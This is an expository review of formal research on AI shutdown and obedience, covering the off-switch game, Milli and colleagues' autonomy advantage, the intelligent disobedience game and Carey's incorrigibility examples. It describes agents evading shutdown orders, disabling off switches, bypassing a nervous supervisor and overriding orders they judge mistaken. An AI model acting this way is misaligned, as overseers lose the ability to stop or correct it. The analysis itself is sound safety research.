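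Carey and Everitt's running example of a chatbot shows why they intervene on the request instead of waiting for one. Training rewards the chatbot for keeping people in conversation. Suppose it charms its users so thoroughly that nobody ever asks it to shut down. It then never ignores a request, so it meets a weaker condition that they call obedience "on distribution". But if somebody inserted a shutdown request into the conversation, the chatbot might open a new window and go on talking, which would fail the full definition.

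This is close to rewriting the manager's note to see what the worker does. It shows that the system's behaviour matches the request, even for requests that nobody makes. It doesn't quite show that the request causes the behaviour, because a program that always shuts down after one second also satisfies the formula. To show causation, the formula would also have to require that the system doesn't always shut down when the request is to continue. The formula doesn't require the other two conditions for obeying, that the agent recognises the request as a request and acts for that reason. The model also covers cases in which the request itself cuts the power, so a robot that its user can reliably unplug counts as obedient in this sense.

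Carey and Everitt deliberately chose a behavioural definition. It is easier to test than one that refers to the agent's intentions, and it requires no access to the agent's internal workings. It also supports a theorem that needs two more conditions. The system must ensure *vigilance*, meaning that the user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would leave the user worse off than shutting down. It must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutdown does no harm on average compared with a neutral baseline. They prove that if the system is also obedient, the user's expected benefit from it is never below that baseline, whether or not the chatbot understands anything.

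The definition separates obeying people from giving them what they want. A chatbot could manipulate its user and then do the opposite of what the user asks, yet still shut down whenever it needs to because it can work out what the user really values. It would not be obedient. The definition is also stricter than indifference. S = 0 requires any subagents the system has created to shut down too, and Carey and Everitt point out that some agents built to be indifferent to shutdown have no incentive to avoid creating subagents that keep running after the agents themselves shut down.

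### A game of disobedience with the labels changed

Unlike these cases, *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) uses the word "disobey" for something the agent can choose. Its game has two players, modelled on a blind person and a guide dog. The *leader* proposes a step, and the *follower* picks "obey", which carries out the step, or "disobey", which leaves everything as it was. Some steps reach the leader's goal, some harm the leader, and the rest do neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader recognises the steps that reach the goal, but can't tell harmful steps from neutral ones. The leader gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, and either one ends the game.

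The follower has rewards of its own. In the version that Hornig and Mirsky wrote for training reinforcement-learning agents, they are:

| Proposed step | Reward for "obey" | Reward for "disobey" |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0 | −1 |
| Harms the leader | −1 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

If the game lasts one step, the follower does best to disobey harmful proposals and obey all others. The leader can foresee this, so if a step reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and gets 1 point while the follower gets 0.

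Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call *safety traps*. Suppose the handler and the dog are on a traffic island and the traffic never stops, so no step reaches the goal and every harmless step keeps them on the island. Each time the handler tries to step into the road, the dog refuses and earns a point. The dog can collect points forever while the handler never gets home. Hornig and Mirsky argue that if a safe route exists, the leader can avoid the trap by persistently proposing steps that lead to the goal, since the follower loses a point whenever it refuses one. The trap is possible because the follower earns a point for each dangerous step it refuses but nothing when the leader walks straight to the goal.

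The follower's policy is a rule that takes the current state and the proposed step and returns either "obey" or "disobey". Renaming these actions "pass" and "block" does not change which policy is best, as long as their effects and rewards stay the same, because every policy still meets the same situations with the same probabilities and earns the same total reward. The follower could then be a gate on a conveyor belt that earns a point for blocking a cracked part and loses one for blocking a sound part or passing a cracked one. An agent that learns the best policy has learned when to let a step through, and it could have learned this without any instructions.

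Renaming the follower's actions shows that an agent can master this game without understanding instructions, so its success is no evidence that it understands them. The renaming doesn't show that guide dogs never disobey, because any mathematical model can be relabeled this way. If an economist renamed the buyers and sellers in a model of a market, people would still buy things.

A game in which the follower had to carry out a refused command once the road cleared might provide such evidence. One could rename the parts of that game too, but the gate would then need a record of the command, and it would begin to look like something that takes orders. In Hornig and Mirsky's game, a refusal returns the world to exactly its earlier state and leaves no record of the command.

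### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, and that an agent trained this way need not aim at reward. He thinks it is usually wrong to see a trained agent as trying to collect points, which is how this report has described the polishing robot so far. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably pick reward over completing its task when it could not have both.

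For example, somebody might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward. But its training has shaped it to deal with rubbish, and Turner sees no reason why it should start going after the button.

Suppose the supervisor notices 70% of the times the robot ignores the stop order, until it reliably stops. The engineers then switch off its learning, and the supervisor gives orders over a loudspeaker but never checks whether the robot obeys. Carrying on would now gain 3 points with no penalty, but if the robot's policy simply links the order to stopping, it will still stop. In that case, the earlier penalty explains how the robot came to have this policy, but the robot isn't weighing the penalty when it stops. The essay *Two notions of a goal*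 similarly distinguishes optimising a policy in training from optimising actions, and notes that only the second continues after training ends.

So we can't infer from the reward scheme that the robot stops merely to avoid a penalty. Training may have taught it to brake reflexively at a certain sound. It may have taught the robot to predict penalties, so that it keeps going when it has evidence that nobody is checking. Or the robot may have learned to represent the supervisor as telling it to stop, and to stop because he told it to. Similarly, parents train children with praise and scolding, but that doesn't mean children never obey.

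Writers disagree about how many agents Turner's argument covers. In a note added in 2023, he says it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it earns, without building a model of the world. A later forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner accepts that some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to reach an optimal policy under the right conditions. He thinks real agents don't meet these conditions, which include trying every action at least once, because a machine that did so would soon destroy itself.

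A simulated robot with one aisle and one stop order can safely try every option many times. In that setting, the calculations with 2.5 and 3.5 points correctly predict what Q-learning will end up doing. But Q-learning doesn't always maximise the reward it receives. For example, Langlois and Everitt's agents would have earned more by disabling the off-switch.

Turner's objection doesn't refute the renaming argument, which is about which policy is best, not what a trained agent is aiming at. The renaming argument shows that an agent can earn the most reward without recognising instructions, but not that an agent trained on rewards never recognises them. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the reward scheme alone that the robot doesn't obey. Turner's account doesn't show that the robot obeys either, because rewards can strengthen a reflex without turning it into obedience.

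To learn more, an engineer could have the supervisor give the order to a second robot nearby, as with the note addressed to a colleague. If that situation never came up in training, she can't use the first robot's reward record to predict what it will do.

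## What does an agent that infers its instructor's wishes do with an order?

An agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning treats an order as evidence about what the instructor wants. How much that evidence counts depends on how reliable the instructor is. By contrast, a robot trained on points its designers award can learn what an order predicts without considering what anyone wants.

### One order and two routes

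Suppose the delivery robot can take route A or route B, and the better route is worth 1 to the instructor and the other 0. The robot doesn't know which is better, but based on earlier deliveries it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that A is. Then the instructor says "take route B".

The robot should take B if she never makes mistakes, but A if she names routes at random, because then her order carries no information. Most people are somewhere in between. An *imperfect instructor* is one whose instructions don't always serve her own preferences, perhaps because she misread the map or said "B" when she meant "A".

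Milli and colleagues model her as *noisily rational*:

P(she orders a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Here θ stands for her preferences, which the robot can't observe, and Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in situation s to someone with those preferences. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so she is more likely to order an action that is worth more to her, and β sets how much more likely. When β is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, her orders are almost random. If two routes are worth 1 and 0, she orders the better one 70% of the time when β is about 1.18 and 90% of the time when β is about 0.46.

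The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. If the better route were worth 5, the instructor with a β of 1.18 would name it nearly 99% of the time. This fits mistakes caused by inattention, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake, but it fits mistakes caused by ignorance less well. An instructor who hasn't heard that a bridge is closed will send the robot there however much the parcel matters.

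The model compares two robots. The *blindly obedient* robot carries out every order. The inferring robot uses each order to update its estimate of θ, and then takes the action that is best according to the estimate. If the instructor is right 70% of the time, the probabilities before she speaks are:

| | She orders A | She orders B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
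| B is better | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

Once she has said "take route B", only the right-hand column is still possible. The probability that B is better is 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37, so the inferring robot takes route A. If she had said "take route A", it would also have taken A, with more confidence. It therefore takes A on this first delivery whatever she says, and earns 0.8 on average. The blindly obedient robot earns 0.7, because it is right exactly as often as she is. Milli and colleagues call the difference the *autonomy advantage*:

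Δ = E[R(s, π(h)) − R(s, o)]

This is the average reward for the action the robot picks, minus the average reward for the action she ordered. Here it is 0.1. The robot's measured obedience is 0.62, the probability that she happens to order A.

On that one delivery, the inferring robot behaves like a machine that drives route A regardless of orders. But the order lowered its confidence in route A from 0.8 to about 0.63. If the instructor says "take route B" again the next day, and her mistakes on the two days are independent, the probability that B is better rises to about 0.58 and the robot takes B.

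If the instructor is right 90% of the time, the robot obeys her first order. After she says "take route B" once, the probability that B is better is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so the robot takes B. One order is enough whenever she is right more than 80% of the time, because she is then less likely to be wrong than the robot's own first guess, which has a 20% chance of being wrong.

### Many orders from the same instructor

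In the full model, the instructor gives one order after another. The available actions change from round to round, but her preferences stay the same. The robot describes each action by a list of features φ, and θ gives the weight she puts on each feature, so that

R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

The robot scores a route by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For example, if her weights are −1 for each minute on the road and −2 for each pothole, a 20-minute route with one pothole scores −22 and a 17-minute route with four potholes scores −25. An order to take the longer route suggests that she minds potholes, and the robot can use this when it chooses between two other routes the next day.

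Milli and colleagues mostly study a simplified version in which the robot's action doesn't affect the next situation. The robot then has no reason to experiment and can choose the best action for the current round. They prove three theorems comparing the inferring robot with the blindly obedient one.

The first concerns the best possible robot, which averages over all the preferences the instructor might have, weighted by their probability, and takes the best action for that average. This robot does at least as well on average as the blindly obedient robot in every round, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects to do better. It can still lose by disobeying. In the 70% case, it loses a point by taking A in the 14% of first rounds where the instructor correctly orders B, and gains a point by taking A in the 24% where she wrongly orders B. The difference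 is the advantage of 0.1.

By the second theorem, if a robot's estimate settles on the instructor's true preferences, its autonomy advantage approaches the largest possible value, and its measured obedience approaches the share of her orders that are right. Suppose the same two routes come up every day and the instructor names the better one 70% of the time. The robot eventually works out which route is better and earns 1 per day, instead of the 0.7 it would average by always obeying. It matches her orders on 70% of days. So a less reliable instructor eventually gains more from a robot that departs from her orders.

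According to the third theorem, the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the instructor is perfectly rational. If she is, each order rules out every set of preferences under which it would have been a mistake. Her latest order is then the best action under all the sets that remain, so the robot follows it. If she sometimes errs, a robot that keeps learning about her preferences will eventually recognise a mistaken order and disobey it.

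This theorem is about the whole sequence of orders. The instructor who is right 90% of the time isn't perfectly rational, but the robot follows her first order whichever route she names. It can disobey as early as the second day. If she says "take route A" on Monday, the probability that A is better rises to about 0.97. If she says "take route B" on Tuesday, it falls back to 0.8, so the robot still takes A. Someone who watched only Monday's delivery couldn't tell this robot from the blindly obedient one.

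### Trusting the first order

The best possible robot has to average over all the preferences the instructor might have, which can take a lot of computation. A robot can compute less by using a *maximum-likelihood estimate*. It ignores its prior beliefs and picks the preferences that would make the orders it has received most probable. In the two-route case, if the first order is "take route B", this robot takes route B whether the instructor is right 70% or 90% of the time. After that, it takes whichever route she has ordered more often.

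Milli and colleagues prove that if any inferring robot would follow the instructor's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too. The proof requires the designers to limit the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always make a single order slightly more probable, and no estimate would be the best one. Robots that take their prior beliefs into account do not have this guarantee, as the robot with 0.8 on route A shows. In the 70% case, the maximum-likelihood robot gives up 0.1 points on the first day by following the instructor's order.

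The agent departs from a first order only if no preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. Suppose a household robot's model has one weight for music volume, so it can only represent a preference for louder or quieter music. If the owner asks for medium volume, the robot won't play it, even if the owner repeats the order, because either preference makes loud or quiet a better choice than medium.

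Milli and colleagues also simulated the maximum-likelihood robot. In each round it had 10 possible actions with 10 features each, and the simulation drew the features and the instructor's weights at random from bell curves. They set β to 2, so the instructor was about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 points less. The robot eventually earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders.

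Milli and colleagues then varied β between 1 and 10. The noisier the instructor, the larger the advantage eventually became, but the longer it took to develop. An instructor who makes many mistakes leaves more for the robot to correct, but the robot also learns less from her orders about what she wants. The people who would eventually benefit most from such a robot may therefore benefit little at first.

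### When the robot is wrong about its instructor

These theorems assume that the robot has a correct model of the instructor. A *misspecified model* leaves out or misstates something that matters. Suppose the robot believes that the instructor is right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Given that belief, it correctly calculates that it should take route A on the first day whatever she says, and it earns 0.8 on average. The blindly obedient robot would have earned 0.9, so the autonomy advantage is −0.1.

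The maximum-likelihood robot doesn't make this mistake, because it uses only the orders she gave. Milli and colleagues prove that its actions are the same whatever value of β it assumes. θ and β appear in the formula only as the ratio θ/β, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and doesn't change which action is best. They suggest that designers may therefore have reason to prefer this robot to the supposedly optimal one.

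This protects the robot if it misjudges how often the instructor errs, but not if it misjudges what kind of errors she makes. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't truly noisily rational. If the instructor confuses the names of the two routes, for example, she will usually order the wrong one, and more orders would make the robot more confident that she wants that route.

A robot can also be wrong about what matters to the instructor. Suppose she wants fast deliveries, but doesn't want the robot to pass the primary school when the children are leaving. At three o'clock each day she orders a route that takes four minutes longer, and at other times she orders the fastest one. If the robot's model includes only travel time and tolls, and the tolls are the same on both routes, the robot concludes that she wants fast deliveries and that her three o'clock order is a mistake, so it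 drives past the school.

In the simulations, robots that were missing features departed from orders more often than they would have with the correct model. Their autonomy advantage was sometimes negative, meaning the instructor would have been better off with blind obedience. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than with the correct model, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. An extra feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order. If the delivery robot's model includes the colour of the road signs, the robot may briefly suspect that the instructor likes green signs and so follow a mistaken order, but it will learn from further orders that the colour doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

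They also propose a test for missing features. For a *burn-in* period of B rounds, the robot follows every order. For each one, it also works out what it would have done if this had been the first order it ever received. It then calculates how often the two match:

Õ₁ = (number of orders it would have followed as a first order) / B

A maximum-likelihood robot should follow nearly every first order, so if this share is well below 1, its model probably can't represent something the instructor cares about. In that case, the robot keeps following orders indefinitely. If the share is close to 1, the robot starts acting on its own estimate. For example, if the household robot gets ten orders about volume and four are for medium, the share is 0.6 and the robot keeps following orders. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when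 features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were.

But the test only finds errors that show up as surprising orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. A forklift, for example, might have a single action called "park", while its instructor distinguishes between parking with the forks lowered and parking with them raised. During the burn-in she always orders it to park with the forks lowered. The forklift registers this as "park", predicts every order correctly and passes the test. When it later chooses for itself, "park" may leave the forks raised. Carey points out that if the good action were shutting down, the robot could pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders forever.

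### Letting somebody press the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already dealt with shutdown orders. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the instructor to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the instructor, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

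Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that being switched off is worth 0. If the instructor misjudges the action with probability e, the robot's options look like this:

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
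| Waits for a judge who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Acting immediately is worth 2 to the robot. Waiting for the judge is worth 6 if she never errs, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Waiting is worth 5 if she errs 10% of the time, but less than 2 if she errs more than 40% of the time, in which case the robot acts without giving her the chance to stop it.

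The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. When the stakes are equal, as here, a robot that favours acting waits for the instructor if the instructor is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The same comparison decided whether the delivery robot followed "take route B". If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, it would not wait for an instructor who erred more than 1% of the time.

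Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational instructor, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If it is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the instructor is perfectly rational. They don't think robots should always wait, however. Their counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows it should drive safely and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

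The robot waits because the instructor's choice tells it something about the action. If a random fault switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, half of what it gets for acting. The fault would stop good actions as often as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

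Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(C)

Here, Δ is what the robot gains by waiting instead of choosing the better of its other two options. π is the probability that the instructor lets the action go ahead, and dπ/dU is how quickly π rises as the action becomes more valuable to her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on what the action is worth, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

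This suggests that designers could make robots easier to switch off simply by making them very uncertain, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful because it has trouble telling which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the average value to the user was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. The more actions the robot had to choose from, the more value the user lost for a given increase in the robot's incentive to wait.

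The 6 − 10e calculation uses a fixed error rate, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) do in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They show that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the instructor judges correctly in each case. The last two can differ, for example if a nervous supervisor stops every bad action but also 70% of the good ones. Waiting for him is then worth 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8, slightly less than the 2 points for acting without him. The robot therefore bypasses the supervisor, even though he would have stopped any harmful action.

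### When the robot and the instructor know different things

In the off-switch game, the instructor knows what the action is worth to her, and the robot knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. In practice, each may know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robot may then do best to act without asking the instructor, even if she is perfectly rational.

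In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The values of running it are:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
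|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she doesn't know which code it has. If her computer is on version 1.0, she would lose 1 on average by saying yes, so she says no. If it is on version 2.0, she would gain 2 on average, so she says yes. The overall average is 1. The assistant raises this to 7/4 if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. This is better because the old code does little harm on the wrong computer, and because she can tell from being asked that the assistant has the new code.

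If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in all four cases and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if an assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting for the instructor is an optimal policy. But if it can communicate only part of what it has observed, letting it communicate more can make it wait less often.

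Giving the instructor more information can also make the robot wait less. In another version of the example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the user can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask her about both kinds of code. When she can see the full version number, it does best to ask about one kind and run the other without asking. The extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, which benefits the user, but the assistant gives her fewer chances to stop it.

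Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent which infers a person's preferences will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to, if four conditions hold. The agent must know the hidden variable that its observations are meant to reveal about the person, know what the person has observed, and be able to control whether it shuts down. The person must not request a shutdown that isn't needed. These conditions are demanding. An agent that met the first two would often know what a vigilant person was going to ask for before hearing the request.

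### Learning preferences from examples

The off-switch game starts with the robot already uncertain about the instructor's preferences, without modelling how that uncertainty arose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. In a *signalling game*, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, she chooses between pairs of risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she likes any amount of butter. It then proposes a new recipe, and can make it at once, keep to the old recipe, or let her decide.

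Benavoli and colleagues reach much the same conclusions as the original paper:

| | The robot is certain of her preferences | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Letting her decide is never worse | Letting her decide is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Letting her decide is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

They also consider the case where sending a message reduces the payoff. A robot that is certain of her preferences then never lets her decide, even if she never errs, because asking would lower the payoff without telling the robot anything new. An uncertain robot asks only if the expected gain from her answer outweighs the loss from asking. In the example with +10 and −10, a perfect judge's answer raises the expected payoff by 4, so the robot would ask if asking reduced the payoff by less than 4.

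Benavoli and colleagues tested this with real learning methods in 1,000 simulations, in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never let the human decide when its learning method gave a single best estimate of her preferences with no measure of uncertainty. It sometimes let her decide when it used any of three other methods that tracked uncertainty, and the results were fairly similar for all three. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as standard neural networks.

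The result of the first method follows from the table, since a robot with only a single estimate acts as if it were certain. Benavoli and colleagues also use "disabling the off switch" broadly, to cover any case where the robot doesn't let the human decide. A robot that makes the risotto without asking may have left its switch alone, and the human could still press it.

In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine comparisons that people can't make. An instructor may have no view on whether a quick route with potholes is better than a slow, smooth one. If the robot requires an answer, she may say "quick" on Monday and "smooth" on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will treat one of those answers as a mistake. It then underestimates her reliability, which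 gives it less reason to let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the options.

### Should a shutdown order count only as evidence?

A robot can be uncertain about its instructor's preferences and still ignore an order to shut down. Carey describes a game with a cautious option worth 1 to the human, and a bold option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her hidden preferences. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it values the bold option at either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about her preferences, and her orders can change its estimate, but it takes the bold option whatever she orders because even the lower value is better than 1. If she tells it to shut down, it carries on, because it expects at least 2 points for continuing and 0 for stopping.

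In 5% of games, the robot has the error and the bold option loses the human 50 points. These losses make the average outcome negative, whatever orders she gives. The theorem that the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about her preferences are correct. Carey adds that other errors, such as wrong prior beliefs, can have the same effect, and that no robot could realistically be uncertain about everything that might matter.

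Carey therefore considers robots with a built-in rule that makes them shut down on command, whatever they have inferred. The human can then order the cautious option and shut the robot down if it tries the bold one. The human gets 1 point from each of the nine robots in ten that work properly and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can reach the bold option without passing the point where the shutdown command works, it does so. The agent in Leike and colleagues' grid world similarly took a detour to disable its off switch.

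Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, the robots that work properly shut themselves down too and produce nothing. If it only matches the reward the robot expected from carrying on, the faulty robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the command would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the command when that would slightly increase it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can check thoroughly, and which works even if the rest of the robot has serious errors. The rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

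Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown orders strict priority through a *lexicographic* ranking of the robot's options. The robot first compares options by whether they respect the instructor's latest instruction about shutting down, and considers its task only to choose between options that are equal on that count. No gain on the task can then make up for evading a shutdown order, whereas a robot that only loses 100 points for evading one will do so whenever it gains more than 100 points on its task. If the instructor tells the robot to stay on, the ranking favours staying on, so the robot has no general preference for being on or off.

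Benavoli and colleagues say that this ranking would be hard for a robot to learn from examples of people's preferences. If designers program it in instead, they could make a mistake in that too, as in Carey's example. But if the ranking is correct, the robot no longer weighs an order to shut down against its other evidence about what the instructor wants. It shuts down even when it has good reason to think she is making a mistake.

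## Is departing from an order disobedience, or the best response to an imperfect instructor?

The instructor says "take route B", but the delivery robot takes route A, because she names the better route only 70% of the time and its earlier deliveries favour A. Whether this is disobedience or just the best response to an instructor who makes mistakes depends partly on what the robot is following, since the words of an order are only one of the things it could follow.

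### Words, meaning, preferences and interests

A man with a headache tells his household robot, "Bring me the tablets in the blue box." He has misremembered the colour. The blue box holds vitamins, and his usual painkillers are in the green box. He has forgotten buying a newer brand, which is in a drawer and works faster for him. He has also forgotten that he has already taken the maximum dose for today.

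A robot that follows his *words* brings the vitamins, and one that follows his *meaning* brings the painkillers from the green box. If the robot follows his *preferences*, it brings the newer brand, because he wants the headache to stop as soon as possible. If it follows his *interests*, it brings a glass of water and tells him he has had enough.

The man's instruction was to bring his usual painkillers, though he worded it slightly wrong, so the robot that opens the green box follows it. The robot that brings the vitamins departs from the instruction by taking it literally, as office workers sometimes do on purpose to annoy a manager. Bringing the newer brand or the water also departs from the instruction, but for the man's sake.

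The philosophical literature on AI alignment gives a longer list of six things an AI system might follow: literal instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows. Informed preferences are those he would have if he were rational and knew the facts, so they might not include another tablet. Values cover what the system morally ought to do, as a person or a society defines it.

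The robot that Milli and colleagues describe falls between revealed preferences and informed preferences on this list. It learns from what the instructor does, as with revealed preferences, but it treats some of her orders as mistakes and aims at what she would have ordered without them, which is closer to informed preferences. When it overrides her order and takes route A, it does so to get her what she wants, not to serve her interests. If she wants something that is bad for her, a robot with a correct estimate of her preferences will help her get it.

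### "Do What I Mean"

Milli and colleagues trace the idea of departing from orders back to the program "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, and describe such systems as acting on the user's intent rather than the literal order. Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM into a version of the programming language Lisp in 1968, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*. It did something quite different from the delivery robot.

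Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, gives the example of a user who types DEFIN instead of DEFINE. Lisp has no function called DEFIN, so an error occurs and DWIM starts. It compares the word with names it has on file, including names this user has typed before, and finds that DEFINE is very close. It prints "=DEFINE" to tell the user what it is doing, and carries out the request. It also corrects an 8 typed in place of an opening bracket when the user misses the shift key.

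DWIM is more careful when the mistake is in a program the user has written. If a function has an argument called N and its text contains an unknown NN, DWIM proposes changing NN to N and waits. It makes the change if the user types "Y" or doesn't reply within a time the user has set. If the user types "N", DWIM leaves the text alone and the system pauses so the user can repair it. The user can also undo any correction.

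*DWIM*, a chapter of a later Interlisp manual, explains that the facility handles errors another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing what the program is for. Teitelman describes a mistake that DWIM cannot correct. A user removes a property from every item on a list called ELTS, then realises that he meant ELEMENTS and has destroyed information he needed. ELTS is a real list, so the command causes no error for DWIM to correct, even though it isn't what the user meant. He has to undo the command himself and run it again with the right name.

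DWIM would be even less help to a user who typed ELTS as intended but was wrong to want the property removed. The delivery robot's instructor is in this position, since she said "route B" and meant it, and the robot understood her. So DWIM is a good precedent for departing from the literal words of an order, but not for overriding what the speaker meant. Teitelman hoped that later versions would represent "the intent behind a user request" and take more initiative. But an assistant that knew what a user intended would still have to decide what to do when the intention was a mistake.

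### The instruction and the instructor

Following an instruction and serving the instructor are different achievements, and a robot can manage either without the other:

| | The instructor gets what she wants | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does what she said | It takes route B, which is clear, and arrives before noon | It takes route B, meets roadworks and arrives late |
| The robot does something else | It takes route A, avoids the roadworks and arrives before noon | It takes route A because of an old report of roadworks, and arrives late |

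King Midas belongs in the top right, because he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and it did, including his food. The goal of Mirsky's "intelligent disobedience" is the bottom left, where the robot departs from the handler's instruction and the handler still reaches the destination.

On the first delivery in the running case, the top row's cells have probabilities of 56% and 6%, and the bottom row's have 24% and 14%.

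We can't tell from any of the four cells whether the robot disobeyed, because the table doesn't show whether it understood the order. A good assistant is usually in the top left cell, so it is easy to overlook that it is doing two things at once.

### The argument from the imperfect instructor

Somebody who thinks the robot only optimises could argue as follows:

1. The order affects the robot's choice only as evidence of what the instructor prefers.
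2. The robot makes the same calculation whether it ends up conforming or departing.
3. Nothing in that calculation marks the order as binding.
4. An agent obeys only if it acts because somebody told it to. It disobeys only if it understands an instruction as an instruction to itself and departs from it.
5. So the robot neither obeys nor disobeys. It takes the best action it can, given an imperfect instructor.

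The first three premises are correct for the robot in Milli and colleagues' model. It picks the action a with the highest expected reward, which is

E[R(a) | h] = Σ P(θ | h) · R(s, a; θ)

Here the sum runs over all the preferences θ that the instructor might have, and h is the history, which contains her orders. The orders appear only in P(θ | h), the probability that she has those preferences, and not in R, the reward for an action given her preferences. If the robot already knew θ, it could ignore her orders without losing any reward.

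The robot uses the same calculation whether it follows an order or departs from it, and the result depends on how reliable the instructor is. So it would be strange if raising her accuracy past 80% turned a disobedient robot into an obedient one.

Nor is this a quirk of one model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply a single formula to nearly everything a person might do around a robot:

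P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The person chooses c from the options available to her, and r is the reward she has in mind. The function ψ translates her choice into a path the robot could take, so the robot can evaluate that path under r. Here, a larger β means a more reliable person, the reverse of how Milli and colleagues use the letter.

If she says "Do not go over the water", her alternatives are the other sentences she could have said, and ψ picks out the paths that fit the sentence. If she switches the robot off, her alternative was to leave it on, and ψ gives the robot's path so far, followed by standing still. Jeon and colleagues say that a robot switched off in a panic should not only stop but also infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad. A row of shoes placed neatly by the front door is also evidence of what people want, because somebody must have taken the trouble to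 line them up. A robot that uses this formula for everything learns from an order in the same way it learns from the shoes.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is stronger about obeying than about disobeying. If the robot takes route B because there is a 69% probability that B is better, rather than because the instructor told it to, it treats her order as counsel, in Hobbes's sense. It therefore conforms to the order but doesn't obey it.

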